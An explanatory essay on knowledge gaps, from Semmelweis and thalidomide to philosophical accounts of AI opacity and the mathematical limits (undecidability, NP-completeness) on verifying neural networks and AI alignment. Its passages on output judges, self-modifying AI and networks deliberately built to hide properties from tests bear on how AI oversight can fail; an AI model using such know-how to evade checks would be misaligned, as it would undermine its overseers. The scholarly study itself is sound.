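In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which took new patients on alternate days. Medical students trained in one and midwives in the other. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers died in the students' clinic and about 3% in the midwives', mostly of childbed fever. Ignaz Semmelweis was a doctor in the students' clinic. After a colleague was cut by a student's knife during an autopsy and died of a similar illness, Semmelweis concluded that the students and doctors were carrying something from the corpses on their hands. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 the death rate was about 1.3% in both clinics.

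Many doctors were not persuaded. They blamed the fever on bad air or on something in the patient, and did not see how traces too small to notice could kill. Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch had not yet shown that microbes cause disease. By the time doctors generally accepted the explanation, many more women had died.

Doctors rejected handwashing partly because they could not explain why it worked. Semmelweis also did not publish his full account until 1861, claimed that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever, and called some of his opponents murderers. Still, his figures were good evidence. Women went to one clinic or the other depending on the day, so the two groups must have been quite similar. The doctors who rejected handwashing because they could not explain it made a mistake that modern trials are meant to prevent.

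People did not understand thalidomide, and they trusted it beyond what they had tested. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. It seemed remarkably safe because even enormous doses did not kill laboratory rodents, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the defects to the drug in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it that November. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve it because she wanted better evidence of its safety.

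In 2010, researchers first identified a protein in embryos that thalidomide binds to. Knowing this in 1957 would have prevented the disaster, but so might the simpler precaution of testing the drug on pregnant rabbits. Thalidomide causes similar defects in rabbits, so the tests could have revealed the danger before anyone could explain it.

### When incomplete understanding is enough

When people use something they cannot explain, they rely on a consistent pattern, such as ether making patient after patient unconscious. This is reasonable only if the pattern is stable, and only for cases like those already observed. Thalidomide was a dependable sedative for adults, but its makers had no comparable evidence about its effects on embryos.

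People who use an unexplained method also need to know where it stops working. An effective theory often comes with an estimate of where it fails, as Fermi's did. Doctors know the limits of a drug with no known mechanism only as far as somebody has tested them. A theory is useful partly because it lets people predict failures under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

Scientists also need to know how large the errors are. Nobody could have used Mercury's orbit as evidence against Newton's law of gravity if astronomers had measured it only to the nearest degree. A trial of aspirin in only 200 heart-attack patients would probably have missed the drug's benefit.

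Finally, somebody has to notice when the method fails, preferably early enough to act. An anaesthetist sees a patient's oxygen fall while there is still time to restore it. The harm from thalidomide appeared months later, in the patients' children, so a doctor could not have detected it by asking the patients how they had slept.

These requirements should be stricter when an error would do more harm. Weather forecasters don't know every detail of the atmosphere and are often wrong, but they find out the next day, and their errors usually do little harm.

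### Firestein on choosing what not to know

In *Ignorance: How It Drives Science* (2012), the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein argues that ignorance can be useful. He says working scientists care less about what they know than about what they don't, and that much of their skill lies in choosing a good question. By useful ignorance he means a gap that an expert can describe well enough to start working on, not a plain lack of information. The sociologist Robert Merton had called this "specified ignorance". The 43 seconds of arc in Mercury's orbit are a good example, since astronomers knew exactly how much they could not explain, and any new theory of gravity had to account for that amount.

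An objection is that scientists can choose only among the gaps they have noticed, and some of the most important discoveries answered questions that nobody had asked. Alexander Fleming was not looking for an antibiotic in 1928 when a mould killed the bacteria on one of his plates. Firestein could reply that knowing a subject well also helps people notice new gaps, since it took a bacteriologist to see that the clear patch around the mould was odd. That reply works well for Fleming, but it is less reassuring about thalidomide, because doctors noticed that gap only after the drug had harmed thousands of children.

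## What philosophers mean by the opacity of AI systems

When Bayer began selling aspirin, nobody could have explained how it worked, whereas some people often know much more than others about how an AI system works. Suppose Anna applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's neural network uses her income, date of birth and home address to estimate the risk that she will not repay. An employee sees the estimate and declines her application. Anna does not know why. Perhaps the bank knows and will not tell her, or perhaps nobody knows. Philosophers call such a system opaque and have tried to say exactly what people lack when they face one.

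### Humphreys's definitions

Most of them start from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a weaker and a stronger kind of opacity:

*A process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at time t if, and only if, X does not know at t all of its epistemically relevant elements.*

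*It is essentially epistemically opaque to X if, and only if, X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.*

"Epistemically" means "for the purposes of knowledge". Opacity and essential opacity are the unknown and the unknowable, applied to a process and a particular knower. The refusal is opaque to Anna today. If the bank sends her a full explanation tomorrow, the refusal will stop being opaque to her, so it was never essentially opaque. One missing element is enough for either kind of opacity, so nearly every complicated process is opaque to nearly everybody.

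A claim that something is unknowable has to state the question, the knower, the means and the standard. Humphreys names the knower. He specifies the question and the standard only through the word "relevant", and says that what is relevant depends on the process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count. He doesn't specify the means. He remarks that humans cannot in principle see atoms. That is true of the naked eye, but microscopes have produced images of single atoms for decades, so what a knower's nature rules out depends on which instruments the knower may use.

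It is also unclear how strong Humphreys's "impossible" is. His definition ties it to the knower's nature, but he argues that simulations are too fast and complex for any group of people to follow "in practice". Another philosopher had written that people could in principle work out any simulation without computers. Humphreys calls such remarks a fantasy and points out that a weather model that takes a million years to run predicts nothing. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes him to mean practical impossibility, which depends on a person's time, money and computing power. On that reading, better tools can remove essential opacity, so "essential" is a rather misleading name.

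### Boge and Grünke's third level

In 2019 two philosophers added a stronger level. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, call a process fundamentally opaque if "any agent with any nature" will always be unable to obtain all the relevant information about it. They also put the three levels into symbols. Let i stand for a relevant piece of information about the process, and let K(X, i, t) mean that X knows i at time t. Without the part about X's nature, the levels are

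opaque to X at t: ∃i ¬K(X, i, t)

essentially opaque to X: ∀t ∃i ¬K(X, i, t)

fundamentally opaque: ∀X ∀t ∃i ¬K(X, i, t)

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ¬ means "not".

The definition in words is better than the second formula, because the formula is weaker. In it, Boge and Grünke replace "cannot know" with "never knows", since what is impossible never happens. But something can be possible and still never happen. If the bank keeps quiet and Anna never finds out its reasons, the formula counts the refusal as essentially opaque to her, although a letter could have told her what they were.

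To decide whether a process is fundamentally opaque, some philosophers imagine a version of Laplace's demon, a being that calculates vastly faster than any human. The demon could follow every step in training and running a neural network, because a program fixes each one. A trained network is therefore opaque only because of limits that humans happen to have. Their candidate for fundamental opacity is the exact velocity of a particle in Bohmian mechanics, which no experiment could reveal if that theory is true.

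The demon's calculation would show that nothing in the network is hidden. Boge and Grünke admit in a footnote that the calculation alone would not amount to understanding, but they think it would give the demon an excellent start.

They also distinguish two sources of opacity, one of which is complexity. Programs that simulate collisions for ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, can involve about a million lines of code, too many for one person to review. But physicists wrote each part for a purpose, usually based on a model of some physical process. They annotated much of the code and tested the parts separately and together, so a team can divide up the work of understanding it.

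A neural network can be complex too. One with five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 300 neurons each has 300^5, or about 2.4 trillion, paths from the first hidden layer to the last. Training adds a second source of opacity, because no programmer chose the weights, and the finished weights do not show how training produced them.

### What the network has learned

Boge points out in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that all three levels of opacity can occur without AI. Even the makers of measuring instruments only partly know how their products behave. He thinks AI adds a second dimension of opacity. People may be unsure how a simulation works in detail, but with a neural network they may also not know what it has learned from the data.

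Even a tiny network can illustrate this. Suppose that the bank asks Anna whether she has a job and also asks her employer. Let x₁ be 1 if she says yes and 0 if she says no, and let x₂ be the same for the employer. A network with two hidden neurons then calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂),

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

y = h₁ − 2h₂,

where max(0, z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but few people would see at once what it is for. If both answers are no, y is 0. If exactly one is yes, then h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1. If both are yes, then h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 0 again. The network picks out applicants whose answer disagrees with their employer's.

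A person can learn what this network does by trying just four cases. A larger network needed a cleverer method in a 2018 study that Boge and Grünke describe, in which the physicists Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that had produced a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that every value of a certain mass was equally common, so the mass no longer distinguished these collisions from the others. The network's score fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing (a perfect score is 1). It had evidently relied on the mass, although the physicists had given it only the momentum and energy of the particles that came out. With another kind of new particle, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also did this for a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off.

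The bank could do the same with income or any other quantity it suspects the network uses. But it will not know to remove a quantity that no one has thought of, such as an indicator the network might have built by combining addresses and birth dates.

Boge and Grünke then describe a harder problem, which they call "model-opacity". The bank might discover that the network marked Anna down because people in her street often fail to repay, but still not know why they fail to. Boge and Grünke suspect that model-opacity may be fundamental, since no algorithm leads from a network's output to the causes behind the data, and even their demon might be unable to find those causes.

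This seems doubtful by their own definition. Their demon knows only the program, but Laplace imagined one that knew everything about the world, so it could look at the street as well as the network. A researcher who talked to the residents might find out too. The bank in this case lacks knowledge about borrowers, which it would also have lacked before it bought the network.

### Different questions about one refusal

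In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel separated three things people may want to know about a computation: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened in one run. Suppose Anna earns 21,000 a year, but a bank teller entered her income as 12,000. An engineer could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not find the mistake, because it appears only in the record of that run.

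If the bank uses a neural network, it can usually inspect the code and repeat the run. It may still not know the algorithm, if "algorithm" means a rule a person could state for getting from income, age and address to risk. Boge and Grünke use the word differently, and call networks algorithmically transparent because the code determines every step. The same network can therefore be transparent in their sense and opaque in Creel's, even when they agree on the facts.

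Zednik suggests that an element of the process is relevant to a person if that person can use it to explain the result, so different people need to know different elements. The teller needs to know what kind of information to enter and which number to pass on. The engineers who maintain the network need to know what happens between input and output so that they can change it. Examiners need to know whether the bank obeys privacy and discrimination laws. Anna may want to know which facts counted against her, and even a complete list of weights would be useless to her.

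This sensibly corrects the idea that opacity is one thing, but it makes opacity depend partly on how much people want to know. A system might not be opaque at all to a teller who never wonders about the estimates. So it is better to judge relevance by what a person needs for a stated purpose, such as contesting a refusal, than by what they happen to be curious about.

When Anna asks why she was refused, she may also be asking for two different things, the cause of the decision and reasons that justify it. Müller (2025) says in *Deep opacity in AI* that people who ask why in such cases want both. "The network gave a high weight to your street" might be the true cause of the refusal and a very poor reason for it. If so, better knowledge of the network would show Anna that the refusal had no good justification, which is worth knowing but is not the explanation she hoped for.

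Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow if the bank could find out the reasons but does not tell Anna. It is standard, or "black box", opacity if the bank's own experts do not know the reasons. It is deep if the experts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Shallow opacity clearly belongs to the unknown, and deep opacity is meant to belong to the unknowable. Standard opacity is less clear, because Müller says that it also concerns what experts can find out "even after research", which brings it close to deep opacity.

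How deep the opacity is also depends on the means. Suppose that the bank wants to know what its network would do with every possible applicant. With 200,000 possible incomes, 25,000 birth dates and 30 million addresses, there are

200,000 × 25,000 × 30,000,000 = 1.5 × 10^17

combinations. A computer that tried a million a second would need nearly 5,000 years, but 5,000 such computers would need only about one. That would be an absurd expense for a bank, but it is not impossible. The same plan is hopeless for a language model, which has far more possible inputs. In neither case would a complete table of outputs explain any of them.

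### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, listed three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, people may lack the training to understand it, or its scale and the way it calculates may prevent even trained people with full access from understanding it.

Secrecy keeps Anna from knowing something that somebody else knows or could easily find out. The bank can end it by writing to her, and a court or legislature can order the bank to do so. The European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, includes a right to explanation, though Müller notes that people dispute how far it extends. Banks often buy such systems from vendors, so they may not know everything about them either. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes how vendors claim trade secrecy for systems used in decisions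 about credit, employment and insurance. A vendor that will not reveal how it tested its system, or whom the errors affect, makes it harder for others to find the system's faults. The institute adds that those who choose opacity are often those who benefit from it.

A lack of training is also a fact about particular people. Anna may not be able to read the code, but she could learn to, or ask someone who can. Calling the code unknowable because most customers cannot read it would be as misleading as calling Hungarian unknowable because most people cannot read it.

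Scale, Burrell's third source, is the only one that affects everybody equally. One person can understand a rule with three conditions, but not billions of weights that all affect one another. Scale is therefore the only source that could make a system's behaviour unknowable to its own makers, though whether it does is a separate question. The three sources can also combine. Even if the bank published everything, Anna would still need an expert, and the expert would still have to make sense of the weights.

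### Critics of "black box" talk

Some critics think that companies exploit the confusion between these sources. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that talk of mysterious machines distracts people from things that companies know and could disclose, such as the data they trained on, how they judged that data, and the system prompt, a hidden text that tells a language model how to behave. He gives the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whose prompt told it to provide "truthful and based insights". People at the company wrote that instruction and chose to keep it hidden, although it can be understood without a theory of neural networks.

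He recalls that earlier critics of black boxes wanted to know, for instance, what banks were using to automate their loan decisions, and were not worried about the mathematics. Such information would help Anna. An examiner with access to the network could also take 1,000 past applications, change only the address in each, run them again and count how many decisions changed. If many did, the bank would have to explain itself, regardless of how the network worked internally.

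Even if a company disclosed all of a network's weights, they would not explain its behaviour. Zednik notes that developers, who normally have the weights, are often the first to ask for further explanations. One reason is that what a network has learned often does not correspond neatly to particular weights.

Salvaggio agrees with Amodei that the inner workings of these models are not understood, and he calls research on them real and fascinating. But he also writes that "we know how LLMs [large language models] work", because they associate words according to statistical patterns. That describes the general method but doesn't explain a particular answer, just as saying that the bank uses statistics doesn't explain why it refused Anna.

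His main point still holds, because it does not depend on that claim. He writes that "interpretability is not transparency", and a company can be transparent about its decisions long before anyone can interpret its network. The opposite danger is that a company publishes explanations of its network's outputs as a substitute for disclosure. Nobody outside the company could check those explanations without access to the network and the data.

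### Opaque in principle

Wood and Rebera (2026) go much further in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper mainly about military uses. They say that virtually all systems trained on large data sets are opaque both in practice and in principle. They call a system opaque in practice when people who might otherwise understand it lack the skill or time, or face too many weights and connections. They call it opaque in principle when there may be no human being, including its developers, who is in a position to understand it.

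They give several reasons why a system might be opaque in principle. The first is that the mathematics or natural laws behind it may not "(yet)" be known. But if people may still discover them, they are unknown rather than unknowable. Another is that a system may have layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify. That may be true, but it is very close to the claim it is meant to support, and it requires an argument that nobody could ever identify their meaning fully.

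A third reason is that some systems can rewrite their own programs while running, so nobody can tell afterwards what code was in use unless there is a record. Operators could keep one by saving a copy of the program at every change. An ordinary trained network, such as the bank's, does not rewrite itself, and its weights stay the same unless somebody trains it again.

Wood and Rebera argue that a machine learning system settles part of its own program during training, possibly with no one watching. People may then be unable to tell which parts come from human decisions and which from the data. Boge and Grünke start from the same fact but reach the opposite conclusion, because their demon could repeat the whole of training from the data and the initial weights. They disagree partly because Wood and Rebera use "in principle" to mean in principle for humans, while Boge and Grünke mean for any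 possible knower.

Wood and Rebera have not shown that logic or a law of nature rules out a full understanding of large networks, even for humans. Their reasons show that nobody can fully understand these networks now, and that doing so would be very hard. To show that it is impossible in principle, they would need something more, such as a proof that the necessary analysis is intractable, or evidence that the explanation would be too much for a human mind even with the best tools. Their practical advice, that people who use opaque systems should have good judgement, does not depend on this. A soldier who has to act today needs good judgement whether the explanation is impossible or twenty years away.

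Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, makes a weaker claim. He calls a process opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the process's steps in time. He says that language models now fit this description and that it is by no means obvious that engineers could always trace the steps even afterwards. Air crash investigators can often work out what went wrong because aircraft carry flight recorders, and he sees no equivalent for language models. That is too pessimistic in one respect, because developers can record every activation, although they cannot yet interpret most of what they record. When a reader suggested that no auditor could ever trace how a model produced its outputs, Schliesser replied that he did not want to rule out future developments.

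## What mathematics rules out about analysing neural networks

Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about programs, and that certain questions about neural networks are as hard as thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Like Gödel's theorem, each of these results rests on stated assumptions, which an actual AI system may or may not satisfy.

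### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The proof that the spectral gap is undecidable relied on Turing's theorem that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will halt or run forever. Turing's theorem has a short proof.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. We could use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. D then does the opposite of what H reports, running forever if H reports that p halts and halting if H reports that p runs forever. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports about D. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

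In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly everything else people might want to know about programs:

*Take any property that concerns only what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property.*

For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a certain password. For any program A and input a, an engineer can write a program B that runs A on a without printing anything, and then prints the password. B prints the password if and only if A halts on a, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The general proof uses the same construction.

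Given a precise definition of harm, "never produces harmful output" is also a property of what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can check every possible program for it.

### One network with a limited input

Undecidability concerns infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question always has an algorithm that answers it correctly, because either "print yes" or "print no" is right, even if nobody knows which.

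Rice's theorem also does not apply to the family of all networks that process a limited input once. Such a network always finishes after a fixed number of multiplications, and it has only finitely many possible inputs. Someone could therefore settle any question about its outputs by running it on every input. The same method works for every network in the family, so all these questions are decidable.

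For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, the number of possible inputs of 100 tokens is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

If each of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that had tested 10^18 inputs a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, together they would have tested about 4 × 10^115 inputs. The fraction of the work they had done, written as a decimal, would begin with more than 350 zeros.

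But we can learn something about all the cases without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without adding every pair.

### Loops and memory

Undecidability can return when a network runs repeatedly and can store its results. AI agents work this way. Typically, a program runs a language model in a loop, and the model may write notes to a file and read them later. Suppose someone tells an agent to check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. If the agent makes no mistakes and its file can grow without limit, it will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. Mathematicians have not settled the conjecture, so a researcher who has every weight in the network can't say whether the agent will ever stop. The difficulty comes from the task, not from how the network represents it.

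The network itself can be very small. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies networks with at most four neurons in any layer. Each network turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. For every computer program, there is a network of this kind that carries it out step by step.

The trick, which goes back to the 1990s, is to store the program's whole memory in the digits of a number. The number is in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for a 0 in memory and the digit 3 for a 1. The memory 1, 0, 1 becomes

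3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

A number that begins with the digit 1 is at most 1/2, and one that begins with 3 is at least 3/4. This gap lets the network read the first digit reliably. It can then multiply the number by 4 and subtract 3, which leaves 0.4375, the code for the remaining memory 0, 1.

Bournez and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether it will ever get from one given range of numbers to another. If the number of steps is limited, the question becomes decidable, though it can still be extremely hard to answer.

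Their proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. If a real computer stores each number in 16 bits, the four numbers have at most 2^64 possible combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. After that many steps the network must have repeated a state, so anyone who waited that long would know everything it will ever do from that starting point. The same holds for any computer with a fixed amount of memory, if nothing from outside interferes.

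### The dispute over alignment

Gödel's and Turing's theorems apply only to systems with unlimited memory, and even for those they show only that no single method answers every question. Many particular questions about such a system may be easy to answer. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* therefore goes too far when it argues from these theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and concludes that powerful enough models will be unpredictable.

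Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check arbitrary programs for alignment, and recommend that engineers build systems that always halt instead. If a system consists only of operations that always finish, and something stops it after a fixed number of steps, it always halts and its properties are decidable. In theory, the properties of any real computer are already decidable because its memory is limited, but one megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, too many to check. Melo and colleagues want to limit the number of states to something closer to 2^80, or about 10^24.

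Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding alternative to checking every input in advance. A second program, the judge, examines each output before anyone receives it and replaces bad outputs with harmless ones, so it has to deal only with outputs that actually occur. This is sensible, but it works only as well as the judge does, and they admit that writing a good judge is the main difficulty. They also point out that halting does not make a system aligned, since engineers could also build one that always halts and is provably misaligned.

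Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a finite system may still take an impossible amount of computing to check. He also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether the statement is true of all finite systems. He argues that an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of these systems, so a lasting guarantee would have to cover them all. He adds a version of Rice's theorem for self-modification, in which no algorithm can always tell whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

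These results assume that the system may change itself in almost any way. A company could instead allow only changes already shown to be safe, or keep each new version switched off until it passes its checks. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that a system restricted this way is no longer truly general, but that depends on how he defines "general". Most people who worry about safety want to know about a particular system, and for them his point about the amount of computing matters more than undecidability.

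### Verifying a network

Many networks use the nonlinear function max(0, z), called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The small network that compared Anna's answer about her job with her employer's has two ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. Its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose that the bank now lets x₁ and x₂ be any numbers from 0 to 1, to record how sure each answer sounded, and wants to know whether y can ever exceed 1. It can't test infinitely many inputs. But a ReLU neuron is either on, when it passes on a positive sum, or off, when it gives 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest is simple algebra:

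- If both neurons are off, s is 0 and so is y.
- If only the first is on, y = s, and s is at most 1.
- If both are on, y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. Since s is more than 1, y is less than 1.
- The second neuron is never on while the first is off.

So y never exceeds 1, and four cases were enough to prove it for infinitely many inputs.

Each case is still fairly easy in a larger network, but every extra neuron doubles the number of cases. Ten neurons have 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of on and off, and three hundred have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these patterns, like the last one above, never occur, but finding out which takes work.

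A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but there is strong reason to doubt that any method can always be fast. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists this result among the obstacles to guaranteeing that an AI system is safe.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Here the problem is whether any input in a given range makes the network produce a bad output. Such an input is itself the proof, because running the network on it once confirms the bad output. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a computer can quickly translate every other problem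 in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, including thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and chip design. Nobody has found one. Most computer scientists believe none exists, which they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A or B" and "C or not A", it asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. ReLU neurons can represent these conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

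1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

is 1 if at least one of A and B is true, and 0 if neither is. A network can test a whole list of conditions this way, with a few more neurons to reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Anyone who could always tell whether such a network ever reports success could solve SAT.

Bournez and colleagues show that the problem is still NP-complete for narrow networks with at most four neurons in each layer. Großmann reports that verifying the properties of a simplified kind of transformer is even harder. It is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the problem. That would remain true even if someone found a fast method for the problems in NP.

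### Finding reasons and circuits

An explanation of a neural network's decision may concern the input or the network's insides. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions about the input. If the bank would have refused Anna whatever her income and date of birth, her address alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Three facts give only eight combinations to check, but 300 facts give 2^300, and for each one the bank would have to find out whether any change to the other facts could alter the decision. Barceló and colleagues found such questions harder for neural networks than for simpler models such as decision trees. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, have since proved that finding a small sufficient reason is hard even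 for a network with only one hidden layer.

Adolfi and colleagues mainly study what happens inside neural networks. They calculate how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in a multi-layer perceptron, a basic type of network that also forms part of every transformer.

It is NP-complete to decide whether some small set of neurons, called a circuit, gives the same answer as the whole network on one input when all the other neurons are set to zero. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, since even checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a mismatch on all of them. It is also NP-complete to decide whether removing some small set of neurons would change the network's answer to one input. Limiting the number of layers does not make these problems easy.

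Unless some widely believed assumptions are wrong, no fast method can guarantee an engineer a circuit with at most, say, 50 neurons more than the smallest, or let her get as close to the smallest as she likes in percentage terms. Methods that use random choices helped the analyst with 360 variables and a pool of mortgages, but they fail here, at least in the forms that Adolfi and colleagues consider.

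Other questions are easy. To find neurons that respond strongly to every picture in one set and to none in another, a researcher can run all the pictures and look at the activations. A researcher can also easily find a circuit that gives the right answer, along with one neuron it needs to do so. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. If neurons are removed one by one in a fixed order, some removal must turn the right answer into a wrong one, because the whole network gives the right answer and an empty one does not. The neurons present just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. A search that halves the remaining range each time finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 runs. The circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

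Engineers can also test how robust an answer is, as long as they have only a few neurons to check. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can remove each one in turn and see whether the answer changes. A group of 100 neurons has too many subsets to test this way.

Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain why the methods researchers use give mixed results. One well-known method goes through the network's components, removing each one whose absence makes little difference. Because it is fast, it cannot always find the smallest circuit if P ≠ NP, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. Its circuits may match the network on the inputs the researchers tried and fail on others. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another fast method, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the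 number of places examined in the network. The theorems allow this because they rule out only fast methods that succeed every time.

### The worst case and the usual case

Großmann argues that alignment is not a solvable problem, but he concedes that results like these concern the worst case. A proof of NP-completeness shows that some instances are hard if P ≠ NP, but the instances that arise in practice may be much easier.

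No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but engineers who check chip designs routinely use programs that solve SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is another problem with no known fast method, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that none was shorter. Practical problems often have a structure that good programs can exploit. Random SAT problems have much less, and the same programs fail on some with fewer than a thousand variables.

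Programs that verify neural networks exploit structure too. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that α,β-CROWN, one of the best, and other verifiers in its family calculate provable limits on the value of each neuron. Suppose the bank only cares about cases where x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 0.4. Then x₁ + x₂ − 1 is between −1 and −0.2, so the second neuron is always off and the verifier can ignore the cases where it is on. If the limits settle 280 of 300 neurons like this, about a million patterns remain instead of 2 × 10^90. The verifier then splits the remaining cases one neuron at a time, recalculates the limits and drops a case as soon as the limits settle the question.

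*SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods for automated fact-checking, credits this combination with making exact verification work on larger ReLU networks. Researchers have also extended verification to systems that locate objects in pictures and to networks whose weights are rounded to save memory. Verifiers can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, typically proving that no small change to the pixels of one particular picture can change its label.

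Large language models have many billions of weights, and it is harder to say what a verifier should prove about them than about image classifiers. "Every pixel changes by at most 1%" defines a range of pictures exactly. Nobody has a comparable formula for all the harmless ways to reword a request, or for what makes an answer harmful, and more computing power would not supply one.

For circuits, there is less evidence that practical cases are easy. Adolfi and colleagues say that training might give networks a structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but that the evidence so far is against this. Different methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of those circuits are not faithful to the network. This evidence is fairly weak, because it may only show that the methods are immature. Programs for SAT were also far less capable in the early 1990s than they are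 now. The questions about a single input are NP-complete, so researchers could translate them into SAT and use those programs, as Adolfi and colleagues suggest. For a large language model, though, the translation would be enormous.

Developers can also choose networks that are easier to analyse. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* deals with neural additive models, which add up the results of separate small networks that each handle one or a few of the inputs. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) is about networks that give a short sufficient reason along with each answer. No leading language model is built in either way, and it is unclear whether one could be without losing much of its ability.

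People with something to conceal may want the networks they build to be hard to analyse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can hide some of a network's properties from every efficient test.

### Opacity that faster computers would not remove

Even if somebody found a fast method for every problem in NP, Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, would still see a reason for opacity. He distinguishes between opacity due to complexity, which includes intractability, and opacity due to what he calls universality, a computer's ability to model almost anything with the same few basic operations. (Universality differs from undecidability, although Turing worked on both.) Because the operations are the same whatever the subject, they do not resemble the thing they model. Greif compares them to letters of the alphabet. A reader cannot learn the subject of a book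 from a single letter, whereas one brushstroke in a painting may represent something by itself.

An electrician could use the bank's two neurons, with the same weights, to work out whether a staircase light is on from the positions of the switches at the top and bottom. In both uses, the network calculates whether its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, differ. A complete analysis of the weights would not reveal whether x₁ and x₂ stand for answers or switch positions.

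Greif thinks people can remove this kind of opacity only with information from outside the model, if at all. Most networks have plenty of such information available. Developers know that the inputs are pixels or words, and they can look at the pictures or texts that make a neuron respond. Researchers recognised the neurons for wheels this way, but they already knew what a wheel was. This approach is less likely to work for a neuron that responds to something people have no concept of.

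## Whether a network's workings could exceed human understanding

A fast method for analysing networks would be of little use if its explanation were a million pages long or depended on an idea no human could grasp. There are several arguments that large networks have only explanations like this, or no single explanation at all.

### Networks without a short description

One argument is about length:

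1. To understand something, a person needs a description of it that is much shorter than the thing itself.
2. Most long strings of symbols have no such description.
3. A trained network is a long string of symbols, namely its weights.
4. So a trained network is probably beyond anyone's understanding.

Some philosophers hold a version of the first premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people understand a series of observations if they can compress it into a shorter form from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones.

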